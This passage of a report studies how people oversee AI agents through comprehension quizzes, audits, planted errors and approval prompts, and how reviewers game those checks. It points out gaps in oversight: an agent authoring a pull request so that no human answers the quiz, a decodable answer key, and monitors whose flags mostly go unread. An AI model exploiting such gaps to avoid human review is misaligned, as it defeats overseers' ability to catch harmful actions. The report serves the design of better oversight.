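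| Attempts | 3 by default | Unlimited | The team decides |

Because the questions are multiple choice, grading only means comparing each answer with a key. Commit Comprehension Gate stores its key in the same comment as the questions. The key is hidden from view, but it is encoded in base64, a standard format that anyone can decode, so an author can get the answers from the comment's source.

The rule that only the author may answer has a gap too. IslandBytes wants the person responsible for the code to show that they understand it, and the program checks the account name to keep teammates and bots from answering. But if an agent opens the pull request from its own account, the agent counts as the author, and the person who approves its work never has to answer.

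sphinx-ci lets the merge go ahead if its service is unavailable. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but a poor choice for a safeguard on a live database. Jarmak accepts that emergencies may justify skipping a check, provided that the system records who skipped it, why, and what they must do afterward.

One of sphinx-ci's sample questions describes a change that adds an entry point to a program without checking who is using it, then asks about the risk. A reviewer who had missed the problem would learn about it from the question, whatever they answered. An ordinary review comment could give the same warning.

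#### What users objected to

The announcement of PR Quiz on the technology forum Hacker News drew about 30 comments (*Show HN*, 2025). Several people proposed having an AI answer the questions. Another commenter suggested submitting a pull request that removes the quiz, since a team that doesn't read its code might not notice. A different one asked what would happen when the model got the code wrong.

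A more basic objection was that good reviewers compare a change with their own idea of how to do the task, and a quiz about the finished code may not help them form one. dkamm replied that the questions could improve if the model also saw the rest of the code, the design documents and earlier discussions. The original version used only the code changes and comments.

One supporter of the quizzes described a bug in code written by a colleague who had since been laid off. Both of the code's reviewers still worked at the company, but neither could explain what it did. Another commenter would consider firing developers who often failed, which would give those developers a strong reason to have an AI take the quizzes for them.

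None of the three developers reports how many people failed, whether they then understood the code better, or whether fewer errors got through. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, gives the most useful account from a user. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, he describes sending a colleague a pull request that he believed he understood, then being unable to answer a basic question she asked. His agent now writes an explanation of each change followed by five questions, and he doesn't ask teammates for a review until he passes. He says the quizzes repeatedly reveal gaps in his knowledge.

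Litt mainly wants to understand the code well enough to have the next idea. He is less concerned with catching errors, which he expects agents to do more of themselves. A quiz could help him understand the code even if it never stopped a bad merge.

### Oral audits of whole projects

A few multiple-choice questions can't cover months of work by hundreds of agents. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for work on that scale at companies developing the most advanced AI. An audit covers a whole contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted its results must explain it to independent auditors.

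The auditors need the expertise of technical staff and access to the company's code and records. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as little human review. They prepare without telling the people responsible for the work, then call a meeting at short notice so that those people don't have time to learn what they should already know.

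The meeting resembles a thesis defense and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or supply answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. For every important aspect, at least one person in the room has to know the answer. Nobody has to explain AI model behavior that the field doesn't yet understand.

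The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing a less critical gap, or a failure. A single critical gap means failure, even if the other answers are good. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that someone understands it. The pause continues during an appeal, and a team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

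#### How many audits are enough

If a share $f$ of contributions would fail an audit, each randomly chosen one passes with probability $1 - f$. All $n$ audits pass with probability $(1 - f)^n$, provided that failures are independent, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ at 25% and 17 audits, this is $1 - 0.75^{17}$, or about 99%. The table gives the number of audits needed at other failure rates. The first row was added to Bodkin and colleagues' figures using the same formula.

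| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but they will miss most individual cases. Suppose a company completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody properly understands 250 of them. Seventeen random audits would find about four of the 250. If all 17 passed, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than roughly 16%, but it could not rule out a rate of 10%.

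The formula also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they caught only half of the teams that didn't understand their work, a 99% chance of finding one would take 35 audits instead of 17. If they failed 5% of the teams that did understand their work, 17 audits would produce at least one false failure 58% of the time, even at a company where every team understood its work. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of a general decline.

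#### Cramming, scapegoats and easy auditors

Bodkin and colleagues expect some people to cram. Besides short notice, their main safeguard is to have auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, such as design notes and decision records. Contributors must also say when an answer relies on something they learned later, but that would be hard to enforce because someone who studied the code the night before has an incentive to hide it. Cramming has some benefit, since someone then understands the system, but it would hide how the team normally works.

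Audits could also scapegoat people who never had a realistic chance of controlling the system. The proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and forbids punishing individuals or lowering their performance ratings. But a failed audit can delay a major release, and everyone at the meeting will know whose answer caused the delay, so a written ban on retaliation may not reassure that person.

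An audit can itself become superficial if the auditors lack expertise, time or access, or depend on the company for income. Bodkin and colleagues propose qualified auditors and a board to oversee them, though few organizations could do this work today. The strongest version of their proposal would also legally bar companies from choosing their own auditors.

They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, citing research on pilots by Mosier and colleagues. That research is weak support, because making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance.

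Nobody has reported a pilot of comprehension audits. The proposed one would involve 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of company staff's. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, while IslandBytes puts the typical cost of one of its quizzes at 5 to 10 cents. The pilot would test whether two auditors independently give the same grades. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if staff did well, it could not show whether they understood everything or the audits failed to detect ignorance. Adding a few mock audits of people who had never worked on the contribution would help, because a sound audit should fail them.

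STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already has a related rule for research papers. Each submission for 2027 must include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. But authors can rehearse a video or read from an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt with a question.

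### Planting errors to see who catches them

Someone can do well in a quiz or an audit and still approve a harmful action the next day. Planted errors directly measure whether reviewers catch such actions, and airports have used them for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag needs a search, and the system records whether they caught the inserted threat.

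According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the method not only for measurement but also to give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and to make threats appear more often. People tend to miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At the lower rate, they also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Doctors screening for breast cancer face even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

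#### Why rarity matters for false refusals

When targets are rare, people catch a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. *XRIndex* summarizes research in which rarity made people less ready to report a threat but apparently didn't change $d'$, their ability to tell bags containing threats from harmless ones. The table applies this to agent approvals, using an invented $d'$ of 2 and 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them harmful.

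| How readily the reviewer refuses | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily, as when harm is common | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| Reluctantly, as when harm is rare | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 23 |

If planted errors moved reviewers from the second row to the first, reviewers would make about 40 extra false refusals for each extra catch. That may be acceptable where a refusal only leads to a second look. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that reporting a threat at an airport leads to a further search of the bag, so the passenger usually loses a few minutes. An agent system could likewise send a refused command to a colleague instead of canceling it.

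The effect also complicates measurement. If a company plants one bad action in every 50 prompts when the real rate is one in 500, its reviewers may catch a larger share of bad actions in the test than in ordinary work. Planting fewer errors avoids this but gives less data. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%, so planted errors are better for judging the whole review process than for ranking individual reviewers.

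#### Planted errors in AI work

Experts can miss most errors in AI output even when asked to check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts examined an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a $d'$ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A company could therefore raise its measured catch rate by making its planted errors more obvious.

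No published test of this kind has covered the people who review agents inside AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. A company would hide flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout its agents' work and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would also submit flawed proposals for major decisions, such as releasing a model, and count how many the responsible people overruled. The company would share the results with governments or publish them in safety reports.

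Such a test would need separate results for the monitors and the people. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Most hidden flaws would never reach a person, so testers would have to put some directly among the records people read to measure the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes them look better than they are.

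*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests past near misses as another source of test cases to add to the stream of approvals. For cases with no obvious right answer, people with plenty of time would first work out what the decision should have been. The company could then see how often reviewers with a normal workload reached the same decision. Near misses would be more realistic than invented dangerous commands, but they would leave out hazards that nobody has noticed.

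Reid and colleagues also recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in finished work, why it happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. Reviewers who did this well but missed planted errors would need help spotting or refusing bad actions, not just more explanation.

#### Keeping reviewers' trust

Planted errors require some deception. Reviewers should know that the company uses them, even if they don't know when. The system should reveal each one as soon as the decision is final. Otherwise, a developer might spend an hour investigating a command that never existed, or blame the agent for a mistake it didn't make.

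Using the results to discipline reviewers would make the results less reliable. Reviewers who feared a bad score could refuse anything unfamiliar, which would raise the catch rate and slow everyone down. They might also warn each other about known test cases. Giving reviewers immediate, private feedback would keep the part of the airport system that helps screeners learn.

### Who writes the questions and grades the answers

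A planted error has a known right answer because someone chose the error. A quiz about a real action needs an answer key, and what a pass means depends largely on where that key comes from. If the acting agent supplies both the summary and the quiz, a pass shows only that the reviewer agrees with the agent's account. Litt uses this arrangement, which may be good enough for learning how working code is organized but is a poor way to find out whether the agent overlooked something.

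#### A separate model

Another AI model has no incentive to defend the first agent's summary and may catch different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many passages that were correct.

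The missing billing check in the `plan_code` case is also an omission. A separate model that saw only the proposed deletion would have no more reason to ask about billing than the agent did. It would need access to the other repositories or the query log to write a better question, so separate evidence matters more here than having a separate model write the question.

#### A fixed template

With a template, every change gets the same kinds of questions, so the agent can't steer the quiz away from a weak point. *Quizzing Before Approving*, a set of instructions for AI agents, has the reviewer restate the change, name an alternative to it, identify an assumption behind it, describe how it could fail and say what it altered beyond the task. One or two further questions cover the trickiest lines. The reviewer restates the change before seeing the other questions, because they would give away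 part of the answer.

A model still fills in the template and grades the answers, however, and it must mark any answer containing "I think" or "probably" as wrong. This strictness can backfire, since a reviewer who said "I think billing might use this column" would fail.

The template's example shows how a grader can go wrong. A new line of code clears a stored copy of a user's settings, and the next line fetches the settings from the database. The grader asks why the first line must come before the second and what would happen if they were swapped. In the code shown, the requester would get the same settings in either order, unless the database function also uses the stored copy. A reviewer who pointed this out might have to keep trying until they gave the answer the grader expected.

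One remedy is to base the answer key on something that doesn't depend on a model's output. Mergify describes a quiz that bases each correct answer on one of the software's existing tests, though a few of the options meant to be wrong were also correct. A commenter on PR Quiz described an earlier research project that checked developers' answers by analyzing the program. For a database deletion, the query log can provide the correct answers.

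#### A human examiner

A human examiner can ask follow-up questions and recognize a correct answer that isn't in the answer key. After Litt had read a whole change, a colleague exposed his misunderstanding of it with one basic question. But examiners also need more than the agent's summary, so Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to examine the work itself and rely on their own understanding.

| Who writes and grades | Likely question about `plan_code` | Main weakness |
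|---|---|---|
| The acting agent | Does any application code refer to the column? | Its answer key repeats its own mistake |
| A separate model that sees the same change | What does the rollback script restore? | It doesn't know about the billing program |
| A fixed template with a key from the query log | Which programs have read the column in the past 60 days? | Someone has to foresee that this kind of question matters |
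| A human examiner | How do you know that nothing outside this repository uses it? | Takes too much expert time for routine approvals |

For the riskiest approvals, the best starting point looks like a fixed question with an answer key taken from the log, and a person available to settle disputes. In an ordinary quiz, a reviewer whose answer doesn't match the key has to try again, but before an irreversible action, a mismatch should stop the approval until someone finds out whether the reviewer or the key is right.

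## How reviewers learn to pass a check without understanding

The first time a reviewer has to say which programs read a database column, they may check the query log to find out. By the thirtieth time, they know where the answer usually is, which answers pass and how little of the log they need to read. Some of this knowledge is useful expertise, but the rest raises the pass rate without improving understanding. A company that records only passes can't tell the two apart.

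### They stop noticing

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something that keeps appearing and hasn't mattered so far. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) studied it in security dialogs, the windows that ask users to approve something risky. They tested designs that block the risky button until the user waits for an animation to highlight or reveal the important text, moves the mouse across that text, or retypes it with pasting disabled.

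In one experiment, 872 crowd workers clicked "Yes" on as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. A status line in each dialog showed how many they had dismissed, which they didn't need to know. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time it appeared, 14% of workers with a plain dialog followed the instruction, compared with 43% to 73% of those with blocking designs, of which retyping worked best. Putting the text in yellow on black barely helped.

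Everyone in that experiment had already clicked through many dialogs, so it couldn't show whether the blocking designs resisted habituation or were better from the start. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, Bravo-Lillo's 2014 doctoral thesis, reports a larger version with 2,567 people that varied the amount of repetition. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Design | Noticed after 1 dialog | After 20 dialogs | After 150 seconds of dialogs | Median time on the 20th dialog |
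|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 s |
| Animation and delay | 83% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 s |
| Move the mouse across the text | 58% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 s |
| Retype the text | 71% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 s |

With the delay, fewer people noticed the change as repetition increased, although the delay still worked much better than the plain dialog throughout. The two designs that made people do something with the text stayed effective, as Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues also found in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). A delay performed about as well as other forcing functions in the 15-minute carbohydrate experiment, but the repetition results suggest that after enough exposures it would hold people's attention less well than a design that makes them do something with the text.

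The experiment lasted ten minutes, though, and real habituation builds over months. People can also follow an instruction to press "No" without understanding a risk. Bravo-Lillo suspects that retyping improved with repetition because people grew tired of typing and wanted to leave, a motive that wouldn't help a reviewer judge a database command. At 200 prompts a day, retyping would take about 43 minutes and the mouse movement about 13.

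Noticing the text doesn't guarantee a refusal either. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game website asked crowd workers to install a Microsoft program. For some of them, the dialog named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 53 of 87 people installed the program. When people had to retype the false name before installing, 31 of 96 still did. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick the name out of a list, so most had noticed it and installed the program anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

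Of the 59 people in the retyping group who could identify the false publisher, 36 (61%) didn't install the program. This is rare evidence on the last two links of the four-link model, from understanding to seeing the hazard and from seeing it to refusing. The model's assumed values for those links multiply to 54%. But 40% of people also declined the genuine Microsoft version under the same design, so some of the 36 probably had other reasons for not installing the program.

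Making people wait longer may only make them refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When a game asked for access to all the files on the computer, 27% of people agreed after a five-second delay and 19% after a ten-second delay. Agreement to a harmless request to store a cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

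There is better evidence for using checks rarely. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite research in which showing warnings less often, or changing their appearance, reduced habituation. The benefit of changing the design can be temporary. In an experiment by Kim and Wogalter, people became more alert when they saw a new design, but less alert again when the familiar one returned. A rare check should also look different from an ordinary permission prompt, because people who are used to one kind of notification pay less attention to others that resemble it.

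### They exploit the format

Someone who guesses at three questions with four options each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. If every attempt has new questions, the chance of passing within $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^k$$

If the check repeats the same questions and marks each wrong answer, the guesser can eliminate one option per unsolved question on each attempt. The chance of having found a given answer by attempt $k$ is then $k/4$, and the chance of having found all three is $(k/4)^3$.

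| Attempts allowed | New questions each time | Same questions, wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 100% |

Retries help a guesser mainly because the system shows which answers were wrong. If it repeated the same questions but reported only an overall failure, a guesser would have a 4.7% chance of passing within three attempts, about the same as with new questions. But people learn more from a test when they find out what they got wrong. A system can give that feedback and still limit guessing by explaining the mistake and then asking a new question about the same point.

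At five seconds per attempt, guessing through marked questions takes an average of about 17 seconds. With new questions it takes an average of 64 attempts, or more than five minutes, and the reviewer could have investigated the `plan_code` deletion in that time. Retake delays also work much better with new questions. A one-minute wait before each retake would add an average of more than an hour, compared with about two and a half minutes for marked questions.

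These calculations assume that the reviewer knows nothing and that the options look equally plausible. If a reviewer can rule out two obviously wrong options in each question, the chance of passing within three attempts rises from 4.6% to 33%, even with new questions on each attempt.

Children do this kind of guessing in school. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use tutoring software for a lesson on scatterplots. Some students typed 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepted a number, ticked every box in turn, or kept asking for hints until the software gave them the answer. The researchers call this "gaming the system". They saw it in only 3% of their 20-second observations, but they saw 24% of the students do it at least once.

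The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on a test after the lesson, compared with 78% for the 53 students whom nobody saw gaming. The heavy gamers also knew less beforehand, but students who started with similarly low scores and whom nobody saw gaming averaged 68%. That 24-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but across all 70 students, those who gamed more scored lower even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge and general achievement.

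Chatting with classmates took up much more time than gaming but had no significant link with test scores. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game the steps they find hardest, where they lose the most learning by doing so. A student who stops to chat still has to solve the problem afterwards. Reviewers might likewise answer easy checks honestly and guess at the confusing ones, where a hidden hazard is more likely. Another possibility is that students who game care about finishing rather than learning, in which case preventing gaming might not teach them anything.

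The study can't show that gaming caused the lower scores. *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, explains that the study was originally meant to examine off-task behavior in general. By 2004, designers of tutoring software had tried removing hints that gave away answers and adding a delay between hints, but nobody had conclusively shown that either helped. Baker and colleagues warned of an arms race in which students find a new trick for each new obstacle, while the obstacles hinder students who use hints properly. They preferred software that detects gaming as it happens and responds only to the students who do it.

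### They give empty reasons

A reviewer who must write a justification has no answer options to guess from. Hospitals have long used this approach in prescribing software, which often asks clinicians why they are overriding a drug warning.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians overrode 95% of them. For 38% of the overrides, they chose the menu option that meant no reason, and for another 43% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert. They typed in the text box for about 1 override in 300, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

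Requiring reviewers to give a reason ensures that they enter one, but it doesn't necessarily improve their reasons. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital where staff had to choose a reason from a menu to override the most serious alerts, so they responded to 100% of them. The researchers still concluded that staff ignored a substantial number of alerts.

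A clinician who enters an empty reason may still have had a reason for the override. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Saudi overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample heavily overrepresented rare alert types, and reweighting the results by how often physicians overrode each type raises the figure to about 87%.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared the reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug interaction alerts with what they did afterwards. It examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of US primary care practices. A third of the overrides were inappropriate, and many put patients at risk of serious harm. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had chosen the reason "Will monitor as recommended". According to patient records, clinicians ordered the relevant test (such as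 a blood clotting test within three weeks) on time in only 43 of these cases (36%).

In another 80 cases, clinicians had chosen "Other" and left the explanation blank. The researchers found a likely reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. Many of these unexplained decisions were sensible, while most of the promises to monitor were not kept. Some clinicians may have meant to order the test and forgotten, but the record was just as misleading.

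"Will monitor" and claims that the patient had already tolerated the drug were also among the most common reasons for overriding alerts in the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020). A later reader can learn little about a particular case from stock phrases that fit every case.

Free-text responses can be useful when people have something to say. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians entered 98 comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation or explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, while others complained that the alert disrupted their work. The designers could use comments like these to correct the alert.

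Grading reviewers' written answers would catch nonsense such as "CCCC", but a grader who checks only whether an answer sounds reasonable would accept "will monitor as recommended". Grading also gives reviewers a reason to replace obvious nonsense with plausible filler, which is harder to spot. The template in *Quizzing Before Approving* gives instructions for having a model grade reviewers' explanations, but it does not test whether grading helps.

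The system could make better use of the reason by requiring the reviewer to act on it. A clinician who promises to monitor a patient could have to order the blood test before the prescription goes through. Slight and colleagues report that the software let clinicians order tests at that point but didn't require it. Similarly, a reviewer who says that a backup of `plan_code` exists could have to select the backup, and the system could confirm that it contains the column. This would check the claim even if it didn't improve the reviewer's understanding.

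### They learn the check itself

People also get faster at the physical steps of a check, which can be harmless. In the 2013 habituation experiment, the median time to make the mouse movement fell from 37 seconds on the first dialog to about five seconds with practice. In the larger experiment, people who had practiced the movement still noticed the changed text as often as beginners. A falling response time is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are gaming the check.

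It is more serious when reviewers learn the answers. Survey takers who have seen the sports trap before can pass it without reading the next paragraph any more carefully. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen ten quizzes on database changes may know before reading the command that the answer about rollback is usually "no".

Fixed questions are especially easy to learn because their answers tend to repeat. Suppose 95% of the columns agents propose to delete are unused. A reviewer who always answers "none" when asked which programs read the column will pass 95% of the time without opening the query log. The answer will be wrong only when the column is in use. If a wrong answer stops the approval until someone investigates, the system will catch the `plan_code` deletion even though the reviewer never checked the log. If the reviewer is allowed another attempt instead, they will try a different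 answer.

New questions reduce this kind of learning, but the supply can run out. Some of the tutoring programs that Baker and colleagues describe advance students only after they show a skill on their first try, so guessing 1, 2, 3, 4 in turn shouldn't help. But the software eventually repeats problems the student has already seen, and teachers sometimes move slow students on to keep them with the class, so a patient student can reach the next lesson without learning the current one. A company with a few hundred database changes a year might run out of good questions just as quickly.

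Reviewers can also get answers from other people. Students who gamed more also talked more with teachers and classmates about the material, perhaps because they were collecting answers or because teachers went over to help those they saw guessing. A reviewer who asks a colleague about `plan_code` could just be getting the answer or might be learning about the billing program, and the system would record a pass either way.

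### They let AI answer

Language models can answer most factual questions about a passage and write a fluent justification for almost anything. A reviewer can paste a comprehension question into one in seconds, so open-ended questions have lost their main advantage over multiple choice. Kittur and colleagues got better article ratings by asking workers for keywords, partly because inventing plausible keywords took about as long as finding real ones. A reviewer with an AI assistant can now fake them with almost no effort.

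A reviewer can paste the question into an AI model in 15 seconds, while investigating the action takes five minutes. As with copied answers, pasting takes less time on average unless the check rejects more than 95% of AI-written answers. A grader can reject the wrong answers but can't distinguish a correct answer written by an AI from one written by the reviewer.

In the `plan_code` case, if the assistant sees only the agent's summary, it will probably answer that nothing reads the column, and an answer key based on the query log will show that this is wrong. If the assistant can search the log, it may correctly name the billing program, and the reviewer could paste that answer without reading it and then approve the deletion.

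That outcome would be absurd, because the system would have received a warning and scored it as a pass. An answer that reveals a hazard should stop the action, whoever wrote it. And if an AI system can reliably find the answer in the company's records, it should do so before the prompt appears and show the reviewer the result. People would then answer only questions about things the records don't contain, such as whether "unused columns" was meant to include columns that other teams use.

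Banning AI help would also stop people who use it well. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who worked to understand the assistant's code did far better on the later quiz than those who just handed over the coding. A reviewer who asks an assistant to explain the billing program may be gaining the understanding the check is meant to ensure.

Oral answers make it harder to use AI help unnoticed, because the reviewer has little time to paste a follow-up question into an AI tool. If a reviewer reads out "the billing program reads it monthly", the questioner can ask what customers would see on the first of the month. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits, which are still only a proposal, would have reviewers answer aloud and would limit their use of AI. Over a video call, a reviewer could still read answers from a screen.

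### When skipping a check makes sense

A reviewer can take a shortcut without committing misconduct. At the Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs physicians ordered for inpatients. A physician who wanted to prescribe 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate-drug warnings. Typing "CCCC" was a reasonable way to get the patient the right dose.

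A developer who has to explain the deletion of a scratch file for the tenth time that day is in the same position. The useful response is to stop asking for these explanations, since punishing the developer would only make them longer.

But removing false alarms isn't always enough. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had already tuned their software to show fewer unimportant alerts, and a third of the sampled overrides were still inappropriate. The researchers chose the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, so the share across all clinicians may be lower.

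It is sensible to hurry through harmless actions, but a habituated reviewer treats dangerous ones the same way. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the recorded reaction was not life-threatening and 98.5% when it was, which looks more like habituation. But some of the recorded allergies may have been wrong or out of date, in which case overriding even an alert for a life-threatening reaction could be correct. For agent actions, a company can settle the question by planting errors and comparing how reviewers handle these known hazards with how they handle routine actions.

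The tutoring study is also a reason not to make checks harder for everyone, since only 11% of the students gamed heavily. A company that sees a reviewer repeatedly pass checks within seconds could first find out whether the actions were harmless, then offer the reviewer help or send riskier actions to someone else.

### Records of understanding that did not exist

If a reviewer games a check, the action goes ahead as it would have without one, but the company now has a record suggesting that a person understood it. How much that record is worth depends on how easily someone without understanding can pass. Suppose that 40% of reviewers understand an action and always pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a reviewer who passed understood the action is:

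$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6g}$$

Here $g$ is the chance that a reviewer who doesn't understand the action passes anyway.

| What reviewers without understanding do | Chance they pass ($g$) | Chance that a pass reflects understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Guess once at three four-option questions | 1.6% | 98% |
| Guess up to three times with wrong answers marked | 42% | 61% |
| Paste a correct answer from an AI assistant | 100% | 40% |

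The company learns nothing new from a pass in the bottom row, but a pass in any of the three rows can produce the same log entry. Someone investigating the missing invoice prices might read in the log that the reviewer had understood the deletion and conclude that the reviewer had knowingly accepted the risk. The company would then blame the reviewer instead of fixing the check.

A gamed check is worse than no check when people rely on the record of passes and give up a better safeguard. Suppose a company lets reviewers overrule a classifier like Anthropic's once they pass a quiz. The company might never have allowed this without the quiz. If the quiz changed none of the reviewers' decisions and they behaved like the testers in Anthropic's controlled study, the catch rate would fall from 89% to 13.6%. The fall might be smaller, because real reviewers would probably take more care after seeing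 that the classifier had blocked a command.

False records can also mislead colleagues. A doctor who reads "will monitor as recommended" in a patient's record may assume that someone has arranged the test, whereas an entry of "CCCC" would mislead nobody. An approval log would likewise be less misleading if it recorded what the reviewer did, such as passing on the third attempt, after nine seconds, without opening the query log. That entry doesn't imply that the reviewer understood the action, and a second reviewer who saw it would know to look at the deletion again.
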